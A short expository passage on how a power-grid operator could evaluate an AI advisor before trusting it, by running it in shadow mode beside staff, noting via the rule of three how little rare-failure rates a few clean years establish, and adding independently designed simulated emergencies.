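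Regulators can limit a new robotaxi company to 100 cars in one city, but a grid operator can't isolate a small piece of a continental grid and expect it to behave like the whole. The operator can instead run the AI alongside its staff for a few years, without letting it control anything, and compare its advice with what they did. Such a trial costs little and exposes nobody to risk. The operator would learn a lot about how the AI performs on ordinary days, but dangerous days are rare. By the rule of three, even three years without a serious mistake would rule out only a rate above about one a year. The operator would therefore also have to test the AI in simulated emergencies, including some that an outside assessor invented and the AI's maker had never seen.
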